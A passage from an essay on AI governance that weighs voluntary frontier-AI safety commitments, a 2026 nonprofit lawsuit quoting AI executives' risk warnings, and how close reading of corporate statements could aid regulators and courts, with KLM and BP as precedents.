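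Adding deadlines after two months supports Christensen and colleagues, because the companies now have definite dates to meet. But the new wording is firmer in some places than in others. Hiring an auditor is easy to check if the company names the firm, yet Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditor's work, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting can fail to hold one without breaking its commitment. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them, so "agreed" would be more accurate.

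In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The record of Responsible Care supports his doubts about promises without penalties. But the AI companies' plan does include outside auditors, who could make a difference if they publish what they find.

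A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It could try to treat a broken safety promise the same way if consumers had reason to rely on the promise. Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, so this may not happen soon.

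### Company leaders' warnings as evidence in court

Six weeks after the signing, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued five of the same companies, but not Nvidia, in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and name five practices they consider unlawful, including the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled and no company had filed a response by 13 November.

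Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens largely with the companies' own words. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 statement that AI will "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and a Google DeepMind paper. The plaintiff groups then agree: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

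The complaint has framing of its own. The groups write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth. Amodei's figure was for things going very badly, a wider category than extinction, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Amodei also gave a three-in-four chance that things go well. Altman's remark dates from the year OpenAI was founded, long before any of the models the groups want to stop. Lawyers are expected to select helpful quotations, but critics who object when companies quote selectively should notice it here too.

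The quotations, including Altman's from 2015, could still matter in court. They may help to show that the companies knew of the danger, which would make it harder to call later harm unforeseeable. They don't show that a particular model is illegal, and a judge will need evidence about specific incidents and the law to decide that. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their computer systems, and they cite several incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. They also say that they had to divert money from other work to deal with the threat.

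The suit may also lead companies to warn the public less, because an executive who sees a candid estimate quoted in a complaint has a reason not to give another. Securities law limits this somewhat, since a company that is selling shares can't safely leave out a serious risk, even if somebody later uses the warning against it. The groups also quote Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

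### What a close reading can give a regulator or court

A regulator with limited staff could use a discourse analyst to prepare an investigation. The analyst can code each version of a company's framework, as with Anthropic's policy, to produce a dated list of its promises. The regulator can then use that list to request specific records, such as the minutes of the meeting where someone decided that a threshold did not apply. The analyst can also find places where the company told investors one thing and customers another.

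Sometimes a legal case against a company rests mostly on its wording. In March 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 19 environmental statements by the airline KLM and found 15 of them misleading. It objected to vague claims of environmental benefit and to an overly favorable picture of measures such as alternative fuels. Under consumer law, the court had to decide what an ordinary reader would take from the advertisements, which is close to what discourse analysts study. But it also needed facts about how little the measures achieved. KLM had already withdrawn the statements, and the court didn't order it to correct them.

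A case under SB 53 would usually need more evidence than a close reading can provide. Suppose a developer wrote, "We apply the safeguards in our framework to every user," but the safeguards had been off for some users for a month. A close reading can establish that "every" allows no exceptions, and system logs would show that the statement was false. Only messages and testimony could show whether the writer knew it was false. If the writer had reasonably relied on a faulty report from the engineers, the company might have a complete defence. The court would also have to decide whether the error was material.

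The case against BP after the Deepwater Horizon explosion shows how much can depend on internal evidence. The company told investors that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking into the Gulf, in a statement that was clear, specific and named its source. In 2012 it agreed to pay $525 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors. The Commission based its case on BP's own data, which indicated that the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day.
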